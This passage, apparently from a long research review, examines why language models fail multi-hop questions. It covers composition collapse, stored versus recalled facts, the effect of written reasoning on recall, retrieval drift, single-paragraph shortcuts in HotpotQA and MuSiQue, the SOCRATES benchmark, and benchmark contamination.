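The models in the first three rows are within about two points of each other on stability, but at depth 2 they fail 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that pass both gates. For Qwen3 and DeepHermes, Δ_atom is −0.3 points and Δ_comp is 47.4 points. Yu and colleagues call this pattern composition collapse. On a test of single facts alone, the three models would have looked about equally good.

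The depth-2 questions are also the easiest in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues included them as a check on the gates and describe them as trivial for a model that knows both dates. DeepHermes had just given both dates correctly in every wording, yet it got nearly half of these questions wrong, about as many as it would by guessing. Unreliable recall is a poor explanation for these failures. However, the numbers are small (0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19), and DeepHermes got only 16% wrong on a separate set of 360 short questions given to every model.

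The models' recall is less closely matched than it appears. The stability figure is the share of all reworded questions that a model answered correctly, but a fact passes the gate only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. With 79 facts in four wordings each, Qwen3's 87.7% means it got 277 of 316 questions right and 39 wrong. The number of stable facts could be anywhere from 40, if each error falls on a different fact, to 69, if the errors fall on as few facts as possible. Two models with the same stability figure can therefore enter the second stage with quite different sets of usable facts.

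Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast to post-training. They classify Qwen3-8B as trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning and DeepHermes as trained by trace imitation, and argue that imitating written reasoning can teach its surface pattern without the ability to combine facts. Their classification of Qwen3-8B does not fit the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which says the developers post-trained this size of model by distillation. They first trained it on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, then had it write its own responses and adjusted its word probabilities towards those of a larger model. If Yu and colleagues are right about DeepHermes, both models learned from the output of other models.

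They also started from different base models. DeepHermes is built on Llama-3.1 8B, according to the model card for Nous Research's *DeepHermes 3*, and it produces long reasoning only with a particular system prompt, which the shared test prompt does not appear to contain. Because the two released models differ in several ways, the 47-point difference between them can't show which way of training is better. Yu and colleagues describe this comparison as correlational, and their own training runs are better evidence on that question because they start from one model.

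The protocol could not be used to compare these models with base models, because almost none of the base models' questions passed the gates. Before post-training, stability was 0.0% for Llama-3-8B, 5.1% for Mistral-7B and 14.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues treat this as missing knowledge. That seems unlikely for Llama-3-8B, because it would mean the model knew none of 79 dates as famous as the end of the First World War. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so it may have failed to answer in the required form.

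### More events and harder tasks

Residual failure rises steeply with depth. Across the four models, it ranges from 55% to 70% at depth 4 and from 67% to 79% at depth 6. The models' ranking also changes with depth. DeepHermes is far behind at depth 2, overtakes Qwen2.5 at depth 4, and fails less often than either Qwen model at depth 6. Mistral has the worst recall of the four but the lowest failure rate at depth 6. The gates may partly explain these changes, since they select different questions for each model.

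The 100% failure rates at depth 8 are based on 11 questions for Qwen3 and 15 for DeepHermes. The Qwen3 figure conflicts with the paper's breakdown by task, which shows that the model failed four of five interval questions at that depth. One correct answer out of 11 would make its overall failure rate about 91%.

The depth at which failure passes 50% is also hard to interpret. The straight-line estimates in the table all fall between 2 and 4, where the benchmark switches from easy pairs to the three harder tasks. They therefore mix the effect of adding events with the effect of changing the task. Yu and colleagues give only rough ranges, 3 to 5 for the two Qwen models and below 3 for the other two. The below-3 range is inconsistent with Mistral's failure rates, which cross 50% at about 3.6.

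Failure rates vary widely by task type, even at the same nominal depth. At depth 4, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of successor questions, 41.2% of interval questions and 92.9% of ranking questions. Based on this 54-point spread, Yu and colleagues conclude that depth is not the main source of difficulty and that no single depth limit can describe a model.

Part of the spread probably arises because ranking questions require more comparisons than successor questions do from the same number of facts. Four events can go in 24 orders, and a single swap makes the whole ranking wrong. A model can answer a successor question with only rough dates for most of the events, provided it puts each one on the correct side of the reference event. For example, a model that misdates the Black Death by a century can still place it after Magna Carta. A high failure rate on ranking questions therefore need not mean that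 the model is worse at each comparison.

### How much the stability gate changes

Yu and colleagues measured the stability gate's effect by recalculating the failure rates with only the sub-question gate, as in the ordinary compositionality gap. Depending on the model, the stability gate removes 15% to 44% of the questions that pass the sub-question gate (an appendix gives 14% to 48%). Earlier studies would have counted all of these questions as fair tests of combining facts, even though the model did not reliably know all the facts.

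The effect on the failure rate is smaller. Without the stability gate, the overall rate is 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, and the largest difference for any one model and depth is 11.4 points. To see how both results can hold, suppose 100 questions pass the sub-question gate and a model fails 76 of them. The stability gate then removes 30 questions, 27 of which the model failed. That leaves 49 failures among 70 questions, so the failure rate drops only from 76% to 70%, even though the model failed 90% of the removed questions.

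On this benchmark, unsteady recall across wordings accounts for a modest part of the ordinary gap, and most of the failures remain under the stricter test. This is better evidence than the ordinary gap that models fail to combine known facts. But both gates test recall one fact at a time. A model that has to produce eight dates within four sentences may still fail to recall one that it always gave correctly when asked for it alone.

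## The view that models fail to reach facts they have stored

A model can give a fact in one context and fail to give it in another. For example, it may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but name the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it and can't reach it from that question. Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion argue that in the strongest models, such errors now usually come from failing to reach a stored fact. If so, a model could do better on multi-hop questions without learning new facts or getting better at combining them.

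### Testing for storage and for recall

A model may never have learned a fact, may have stored it but not produce it when asked directly, or may produce it reliably. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to tell these cases apart without looking inside a model. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

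The test for storage gives the model the Wikipedia text that precedes Paterson's name and has the model continue it. This recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. Post-trained models are more used to answering questions than to continuing articles, so a second version adds a question about the bassist to the same text. A model that passes either version has stored the fact, or "encoded" it in the paper's terms.

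The test for recall takes the article away and asks four questions. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two reverse questions ask for the band. The model has to pass all four. For each question *q*, in either test, it answers eight times and passes if *g(q)* is above 0.5, where

$$
g(q) = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}
$$

Calderon and colleagues switch off written reasoning in the storage test, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. They run the recall test both with and without it. The combinations give five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the 13 models:

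| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, recalled directly | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Stored, recalled only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Stored, not recalled even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Not stored, not answered | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Not stored, answered with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But Gemini 3 Pro had stored but could not directly recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but its detailed results support 26–34%.) The later GPT-5.2 had stored only 92%, so not every recent model stores nearly all the facts.

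With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58% of the stored facts it could not recall directly, and GPT-5 recovered 64%. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, compared with under 20% of facts they had not stored. This would be expected if reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has stored, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts from which it could have worked out the answer.

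Even with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 12.5% of the facts, and it had stored nearly 90% of those. Smaller models more often haven't stored the fact at all. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the share of facts neither stored nor answered fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

### Which stored facts are hard to recall

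Rare facts are much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, but both wordings of the reverse question for only 74%. With four options to choose from, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. They could recognise an answer that they had failed to produce. This matters for serial questions, which can use a fact in an unusual order. An article on radon starts with the element and then gives its atomic number, but the question about Tesla's age starts with the number.

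Changing only the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall success rates, so they don't contradict the changes Faghih and colleagues found on individual questions.

### How much of the gap the test creates

Part of the headline gap between stored and recalled facts comes from the scoring rules. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it must pass all four of another set to count as recalling it. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66%. That gap is about as wide as GPT-5's, even though the hypothetical model is equally good at both kinds of task. Real failures are less random than this, as the results for rare facts and reverse questions show, but the standard for recall is still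 stricter than the standard for storage.

Multi-hop questions normally need each fact in only one direction, so the single-direction figures are more useful for them. By that measure, GPT-5 fails to recall 17% to 26% of what it has stored, instead of 35%. Even at a 17% failure rate, if a question needs two facts and the model recalls each independently, it will recall both only 69% of the time.

A strong model might also guess some of the answers from the article text, which would inflate the storage figures. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so weak models, at least, can't guess many answers this way. All of the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training data, so storage may be far less complete for facts from obscure sources.

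*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models keep separate versions of the same fact for different task formats. If that is generally true, completing a Wikipedia sentence shows only that the model has the version used for completing sentences. The model might never have formed the version it needs for answering questions, in which case it would be misleading to say that it stored the fact but failed to recall it.

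Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, provide some independent evidence using a different kind of hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, while a random first token lowered accuracy. Because a hint such as "Rudyard" nearly gives away "Kipling", they also compared right and wrong openings of the same answer type that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which suggests they had some knowledge of the answer. But searching over possible first characters without using the reference answer helped little. As in the multiple-choice test, the models were much better at recognising the answer than at finding it.

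### Recalling more by writing more

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured what happens to recall when a model can't reason in writing. They forced an empty reasoning section on three open models. They also tried adding "think step-by-step" to the normal prompt, for these models and GPT-5.2. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with no documents supplied:

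| Model | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Prompted to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |

Suppressing reasoning lowered the scores of the two larger open models by about 14 points each. The extra prompt added at most 1.1 points on this set and 1.3 on a second set, Natural Questions. Ma and Hewitt argue that models already reason as well as they can about mathematics but not about their own knowledge, because the prompt did not help on mathematics problems. It did not help the three open models on those problems, but GPT-5.2 improved from 90.4% to 91.6%.

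The experiments in *Thinking to Recall* suggest two reasons why writing out reasoning helps a model answer a question that has no steps. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of hard factual questions still rose, from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. The filler contains no facts or steps, so the gain must have come from the additional computation alone.

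In the second, the researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. For example, a list of the first nine kings of Nepal helped the model name the tenth. Recalling facts can also hurt accuracy when some of them are false. On the same set of hard questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts whose recalled facts were all true, but in only 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Some of that difference arises because both false recall and wrong answers are more likely on harder questions, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

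It is therefore risky to attribute a multi-hop gain from written reasoning to a better ability to combine facts. GPT-OSS-20B's recall on TriviaQA is 45.2% without reasoning and 60.1% with it. If each question required two facts of that difficulty, and the model recalled them independently and combined them correctly 90% of the time in both settings, its score would rise from 18% to 33% through better recall alone.

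Recall can't explain every such gain, though. GPT-4o's rise from 7.6% to 92.8%, described earlier, came on questions for which it had answered both sub-questions correctly. For recall to account for that rise, the model would have had to fail to recall at least one of those facts on more than nine in ten questions when it answered without reasoning.

### Training on trivia raises a multi-hop score

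Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with outcome-based reinforcement learning. They tested it closed-book on other datasets, including HotpotQA, and scored its answers by exact match and by a more lenient measure. For the lenient measure, another model extracts the response's single final answer, and a program checks whether it contains the reference answer.

| Test set | Exact match before | Exact match after | Lenient before | Lenient after |
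|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The model's exact-match score on HotpotQA rose by 9.5 points, more than doubling, after it practised on trivia. The lenient score rose by only 2.1 points, so about 7.4 points of the exact-match gain came from putting answers in the expected form. The reward encouraged this directly, because it gave full credit for an exact match and half for a longer answer that contained the reference. Someone who saw only the exact-match score might therefore overestimate how much the model's multi-hop reasoning had improved.

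The remaining 2.1 points are a real improvement, and better recall is the most natural explanation for them. The trained model's reasoning on HotpotQA was longer, averaging 188 tokens instead of 161, but Ma and Hewitt did not find it consistently better. Often the right answer just appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one named Rudyard Kipling immediately. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning can make a model reliably recall answers it rarely produced before. Still, HotpotQA results alone can't show how much of the 2.1 points comes from recalling facts and how much from combining them.

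Grading can also make a model seem to have forgotten facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 TriviaQA questions that a model got right by exact match before supervised fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Showing the model four examples beforehand recovered 90% of them.

### Searches that lose track of the question

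Open-book systems raise a similar problem. When a system answers wrongly without having found a passage it needed, it may never have sent a query that would have found that passage. Yet people tend to blame the retriever, the component that looks up passages for a query.

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it calls search drift. The question is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. A system using GPT-4o-mini searched for the newspaper, its publisher and marriage all at once. Although the collection contained the passage about Douglass, the system found a biography of William Cooper Nell, who had written for the paper, and then searched for Nell's wife.

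Wei and colleagues measured drift by giving the system a register of sub-questions. The system fills in the register after a first search, uses one open entry at a time to guide the next search, and answers only when no entry is open or its search budget runs out. The retriever and the documents stay the same, so any necessary passage that the system now finds must have been retrievable before. But a passage that stays missing might be one that no query could find, or one the system still hasn't searched for.

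On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Cause assigned to the wrong answer | Without register | With register |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary passage never found | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| System gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Judge rejected an answer containing the reference | 81 | 91 |
| Total wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

Cases of missing evidence fell by 148, but wrong answers fell by only 18. (In the paper's main results, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, which implies 53 fewer wrong answers. The error analysis includes more failures for the register system than the main results do.) With a second retriever, cases of missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, but accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%.

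Part of the shift comes from how errors are labelled. If the register system closes an entry too early and answers without a necessary passage, Wei and colleagues record a reasoning error. The original system has no register, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. Answers in which the system gives up have their own category, whether or not a passage was missing. The true fall in missing evidence could therefore be well below 148. The register system also read about 7,200 tokens of retrieved text per question, compared with 5,000 for the original, so better-directed retrieval may not be the only reason it found more.

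A missing passage does not reliably show which component failed, and a system can find the right passage and still answer incorrectly. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examines about 6,400 steps of MuSiQue questions. The right passage was missing in 30.7% of them. In another 27.3%, the system had the passage but failed to extract the fact, and a standard measure of retrieval would have counted those steps as successes. The paper also puts such failures at about 9% at every depth, so their true share is unclear. For another search system, *PRISM* (2025) reports that of 181 answers that did not match the MuSiQue reference, about 53% came after the system had found every necessary passage.

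### Errors that recall does not explain

This view is hardest to defend when the model has just shown that it can recall every fact. DeepHermes-3, for example, often compared pairs of dates wrongly even though it knew both dates. A model may fail to recall a date while answering a longer question, but this is less plausible with two dates than with eight. Based on follow-up tests, Yu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the failures on their benchmark to limits on how much the model can compute while generating an answer, rather than to a permanent inability to combine facts.

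Poor recall also cannot explain an error when the facts are in the prompt, as they were when Detkov and colleagues' models failed to follow two links through a network.

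## The view that many right answers need no multi-step reasoning

Models can answer multi-hop questions correctly through shortcuts, which skip the steps the questions were meant to require. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted, but a model may answer "the United States" without working out the year. She is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and the United States would be a fair guess for a host country anyway. A model may also have memorized the answer if the benchmark was in its training data.

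If many right answers arise like this, a multi-hop score overstates both how many facts a model recalls and how well it combines them. The compositionality gap doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model is given 100 two-fact questions. It can answer both sub-questions for 60 of them, but combines the facts in only 20 of those 60. On the other 80 questions, a shortcut gives the right answer half the time. The model then scores 60%, although only a third of its right answers came from combining facts. Among the 60 questions whose facts it knows, it gets 40 right, so a tester would record a gap of 33%, even though the model failed to combine the facts in 67% of them.

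### Questions that one paragraph can answer

Yang, Qi and colleagues knew when they built HotpotQA that some questions might not need multi-step reasoning. They took pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, one with a hyperlink to the other, and asked crowd workers to write questions that needed both. For comparison questions, they paired items from the same list, such as two basketball players. They noticed that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden, so they also had workers write questions about whether two bands come from the same country. They kept 18,089 mostly single-paragraph questions out of the test sets, along with 56,814 that a system of the time could answer confidently. They judged 92% of the questions in the resulting development set to be multi-hop.

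Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, then built a system that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, to read the question alongside one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate with the lowest such score. The system still reached an F1 of 67.1 in the setting with ten paragraphs per question. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8, but on a separate test set, so the comparison is approximate.

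One of their examples shows how this is possible. The question asks what an animal used to be called, and identifies the animal only as the one whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph about the Lomako Forest Reserve that it protects the habitat of bonobos, and then to read in a paragraph about the bonobo that it was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

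The other eight paragraphs describe a French commune, a Louisiana wildlife refuge, and various parks, reserves and islands. HotpotQA's developers found them by searching for text that shared words with the question, and "Réserve Naturelle" returned nature reserves. None of the eight is about an animal, so a reader can skip the Lomako paragraph, find the only paragraph about an animal, and copy out the animal's former name. Even the word "animal" is unnecessary, because no other paragraph gives a former name. Min and colleagues tested their system with every question cut to five words, starting at the question word. This question becomes "What is the former name". The system's F1 on the shortened questions fell only from 67.1 to 52.1.

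People can use the same shortcuts. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions, the serial type, with an F1 of 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not see one of the two necessary paragraphs, still reached 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | Ralph Hefferline taught at a university, and several paragraphs describe universities |
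| One paragraph, because the others are poor decoys | 35% | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | Kaiser Ventures had one founder, so the rest of his description adds nothing |
| One paragraph, because the question is really about one fact | 8% | One sentence gives the release date of an album |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. The 27% is far below the 92% that HotpotQA's developers reported, but the two figures measure different things. Yang, Qi and colleagues classified the reasoning each question required, and their sample included comparison questions. Min and colleagues asked whether a reader given these ten paragraphs could answer using only one of them. A question with poor decoys may well need both steps when the reader has to search all of Wikipedia, where many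 actresses have held government posts.

Comparison questions were harder to answer without multi-step reasoning. The single-paragraph system scored close to chance on those that compare two numbers or dates, such as which of two people was born first.

Harder decoys only partly prevented the system from answering without combining paragraphs. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight spare paragraphs with ones that their system rated likely to contain the answer, its F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on questions with similar decoys, its F1 recovered to 60.1, although it still could not combine paragraphs. Results were similar when the decoys had to match the type of the answer's paragraph, such as other people if that paragraph was about a person (40.7 before retraining and 58.4 after). Post-training on HotpotQA-style questions may therefore not teach multi-step reasoning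 if it rewards only the right final answer, because the reward is the same however the model found it.

When the system had to search all of Wikipedia, its F1 was only 38.4, but much of that fall came from failed searches, so this setting was a weaker defence against single-step answering than it appeared. Given 500 retrieved paragraphs, the system scored 39.1, and when Min and colleagues added the two necessary paragraphs, it scored 53.1.

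### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) looked for shortcuts by testing several leading systems on the sub-questions of HotpotQA questions. They used a neural model to split the questions and extracted the answer to each sub-question. The systems failed a large portion of the sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly.

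This pattern, in which a system answers the full question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong, is the reverse of the compositionality gap. It would be expected if the systems were picking the only candidate in the text that matched the type of answer requested. Some cases may instead occur because a system trained on long HotpotQA questions has trouble with short, machine-written ones. A single sub-answer, right or wrong, also doesn't prove whether the system had the fact when it answered the full question.

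*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, a 2020 paper by Trivedi and colleagues, avoids sub-questions altogether. The DiRe paper defines disconnected reasoning as using each of two necessary facts without letting either guide the choice or use of the other. To test for it, split the necessary facts into two parts, F₁ and F₂, and run the model twice, once with F₁ removed from the documents and once with F₂ removed. The model gives answers a₁ and a₂, with confidence scores s(a₁) and s(a₂). If a\* is the right answer, the model can answer by disconnected reasoning when

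$$
\underset{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}}{\arg\max}\; s(a) = a^*
$$

In the bonobo example, a model that sees everything except the Lomako paragraph can still find "pygmy chimpanzee" and should be fairly confident of it. Without the bonobo paragraph, it can't find the former name, so its confidence should be low. Taking the more confident of the two answers gives the right one, although the model never saw both facts together. The paper applies the same idea to systems that must also identify the facts they relied on. If the two runs together identify all the required facts, the system can pass that test too without connecting them.

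The test detects only disconnected reasoning, which the DiRe paper presents as just one way of failing to combine facts. It shows that the model *could* have answered without connecting the facts, but not that it did so when it had all the documents. The test also suits the models of 2020 better than current ones. A large model that sees only the bonobo paragraph may recall from training what the Lomako reserve protects, in which case it has still carried out both steps.

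### Building questions from the bottom up

HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions, and researchers checked afterwards whether both steps were necessary. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, started instead from single-fact questions and joined only those that passed a check. *ConRAG* (2026), which uses the benchmark, summarises the procedure:

1. **Collect single questions.** The raw material comes from five reading-comprehension datasets based on Wikipedia. Suppose that two of the questions are "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Which river runs through Warsaw?"
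2. **Find pairs that fit.** Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. Here that entity is Warsaw.
3. **Remove loose connections.** A pair survives only if the second question is unanswerable without the answer to the first. "Which river runs through ___?" passes. "Which river runs through ___, the capital of Poland?" fails, because the reader has no need of Curie.
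4. **Join them into longer questions.** The result has two to four steps, arranged in one of six patterns. Some are simple chains, while others have branches that meet.
5. **Add decoys.** Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, twice as many as in HotpotQA, including hard decoys.

Trivedi and colleagues produced about 25,000 questions, on which a single-paragraph model scored 30 F1 points lower than on earlier benchmarks. They also made a stricter version that includes unanswerable counterparts to the questions, which should catch a system that answers when it has found only half the evidence.

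The 30-point drop is good evidence that the checks removed many shortcuts, though some of the drop is probably because a harder benchmark lowers every system's score. The third step also depends on the model used for the check, since a model that was better at guessing might have rejected more pairs.

MuSiQue has a less obvious leak between its training and validation questions. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,424 of the 2,417 validation questions share no supporting document with the training set. Training on MuSiQue therefore exposes a system to part of the evidence for the other 41%.

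Newer benchmarks use similar checks. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) draws its questions from chains of facts in Wikidata and rejects any whose start and end are also directly linked. One rejected question asks what disease thalidomide can help with. The intended route goes from the drug to a protein it binds to, then to the gene for that protein, and then to multiple myeloma, a disease associated with the gene. But Wikidata also lists multiple myeloma as a condition that thalidomide treats, so that one fact is enough to answer the question.

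### Facts that never appeared together

Closed-book tests provide no paragraphs to choose from, and the main shortcut is a remembered association between the question's subject and its answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES benchmark to exclude this shortcut. They paired well-known facts that people have little reason to mention together, such as a person's year of birth and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. The LessWrong question about Tesla and radon should avoid the shortcut for the same reason. The researchers also dropped questions where another simple fact gives the same answer, as Johansson's nationality does, and questions where a name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" reveals the United States.

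That left about 100,000 test questions. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. Only 7,232 questions remained.

Because a model could still guess, the researchers also asked each one the question with the crucial detail missing, for instance in which country the Summer Olympics took place "in the year the person was born". If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded the question from that model's results. They also excluded cases where the model wrote down the bridge entity before answering, since they wanted to measure how well models combine facts without written reasoning.

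The earlier section on combining facts gave GPT-4o's results. They look much the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other leader among the 41 models. The percentages are for questions where the model answered both sub-questions correctly:

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
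| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

These figures only partly support this view. The overall rate is very low, as the view predicts, but with the obvious shortcuts blocked, both models still answered more than four-fifths of the country questions, such as naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located. That high rate persisted when Yang, Kassner and colleagues used Google Search to extend their check for shared documents to the whole web. However, the set is small and rather uniform, with 138 of the 166 questions starting from a university. The researchers suspect that facts about countries appear together, or in combination, more often in pre-training data. This would fit the experiments by Karmim and colleagues, in which models combined facts about a person only if that person's facts had appeared in combination during training.

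To estimate how much shortcuts inflate results, they built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards. The models' average accuracy was about three times as high on this set. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. People and universities that appear in the same documents as the answer are probably more famous, so models may also recall the separate facts more reliably. They also did not filter lucky guesses out of the second set.

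They applied the same search to Compositional Celebrities, the question set used to measure the original compositionality gap, using one open training corpus. In 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A shortcut was possible on 85% of the questions, but GPT-3 may have taken one on far fewer, because the search required only one shared document among billions. Any shortcuts it did take would have made its gap look smaller than it was, so on this point the sceptics' evidence strengthens the case that models fail to combine facts.

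Some right answers do come from combining facts. The Allen Institute for AI has published all the training data for its model OLMo 7B, in order, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues could confirm that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same stretch of training text. They followed 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the full questions (12%) correctly at some stage, and for 12 of those 13 it learned the individual facts before it could combine them. That rate is low, but a remembered link between subject and answer cannot explain these correct answers.

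This view is much less convincing on this benchmark when models can write out the steps. GPT-4o's high accuracy with written reasoning, described earlier, was on these same questions, so it could still combine facts in writing without the shortcuts.

### Remembering the test

A shortcut relies on something true about the world, whereas benchmark contamination lets a model simply repeat an answer because the test question and its answer were in its training data. HotpotQA has been public since 2018, so almost any large collection of web text could contain copies of its questions.

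A model's output can clearly show contamination that is hard to see in its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu. The researchers gave it a few worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. The model answered, then wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with their options and correct answers. Of the next 15 questions it wrote, 14 matched the real ones completely. Knowing science would not enable a model to guess which question comes next. The paper reports that contamination has become sharply worse and now affects base models as well as post-trained ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses a base model as an uncontaminated starting point.

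That test did not use a multi-hop benchmark of the kind discussed here, and what one model has memorised is a poor guide to what another has. When Han and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B questions from a filtered part of MuSiQue without any passages, it answered only 3.5% of them, so it can't have been repeating memorised answers to many. Madhwal and colleagues measured much higher closed-book scores for GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but these are harder to interpret. The model could have recalled the relevant facts and combined them well, used shortcuts, remembered the questions, or done some of each, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data to find out.

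### Taking away one document

Removing a necessary document is the natural way to test whether a model needs it, and Meng and colleagues filtered their questions this way. But as the bonobo example suggested, a model that still answers correctly may have used a shortcut, remembered the benchmark, found the missing fact in another document, or recalled that fact and combined it properly with the rest.

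*FondueQA* (2026), released in November, is a benchmark designed to narrow this down. Each fact needed for a question appears in exactly one designated document. If a tester removes that document, a model that needs the fact has to supply it from memory. The paper calls this parametric compensation, because the knowledge comes from the model's parameters. The questions are also new, so models trained before November 2026 are much less likely to have memorised them than the questions in HotpotQA.

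Models filled the gap better when the missing fact concerned a popular entity, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that rare facts are much harder to recall than famous ones. Performance also depended on which document was missing. The document that identifies the bridge entity could be more useful to a model than the one that contains the answer.

The Radiohead question from the start of the report suggests a reason for that second result, which sounds odd. One document says that Thom Yorke is the band's singer, and another gives his date of birth. A model given only the first, the bridge document, can try to recall Yorke's birthday. If it is given only the second, it has the answer in the text but must remember why Yorke is relevant, and it may pick the wrong date if other musicians' birthdays are there too. A model that merely searched for the only date of birth would do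 better with the second document, so where the bridge document is more useful, this kind of shortcut probably doesn't account for most of the correct answers.

Models also sometimes recalled a missing fact when asked for it alone but failed to use it when some of the documents were present. This happened particularly when the documents mentioned plausible alternatives to the right entity, which lowered exact-match accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, although exact match can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Even so, the result is a problem for measuring recall by asking sub-questions on their own, because a model that answers a sub-question correctly may still fail to recall the same fact when the documents mention a plausible alternative.

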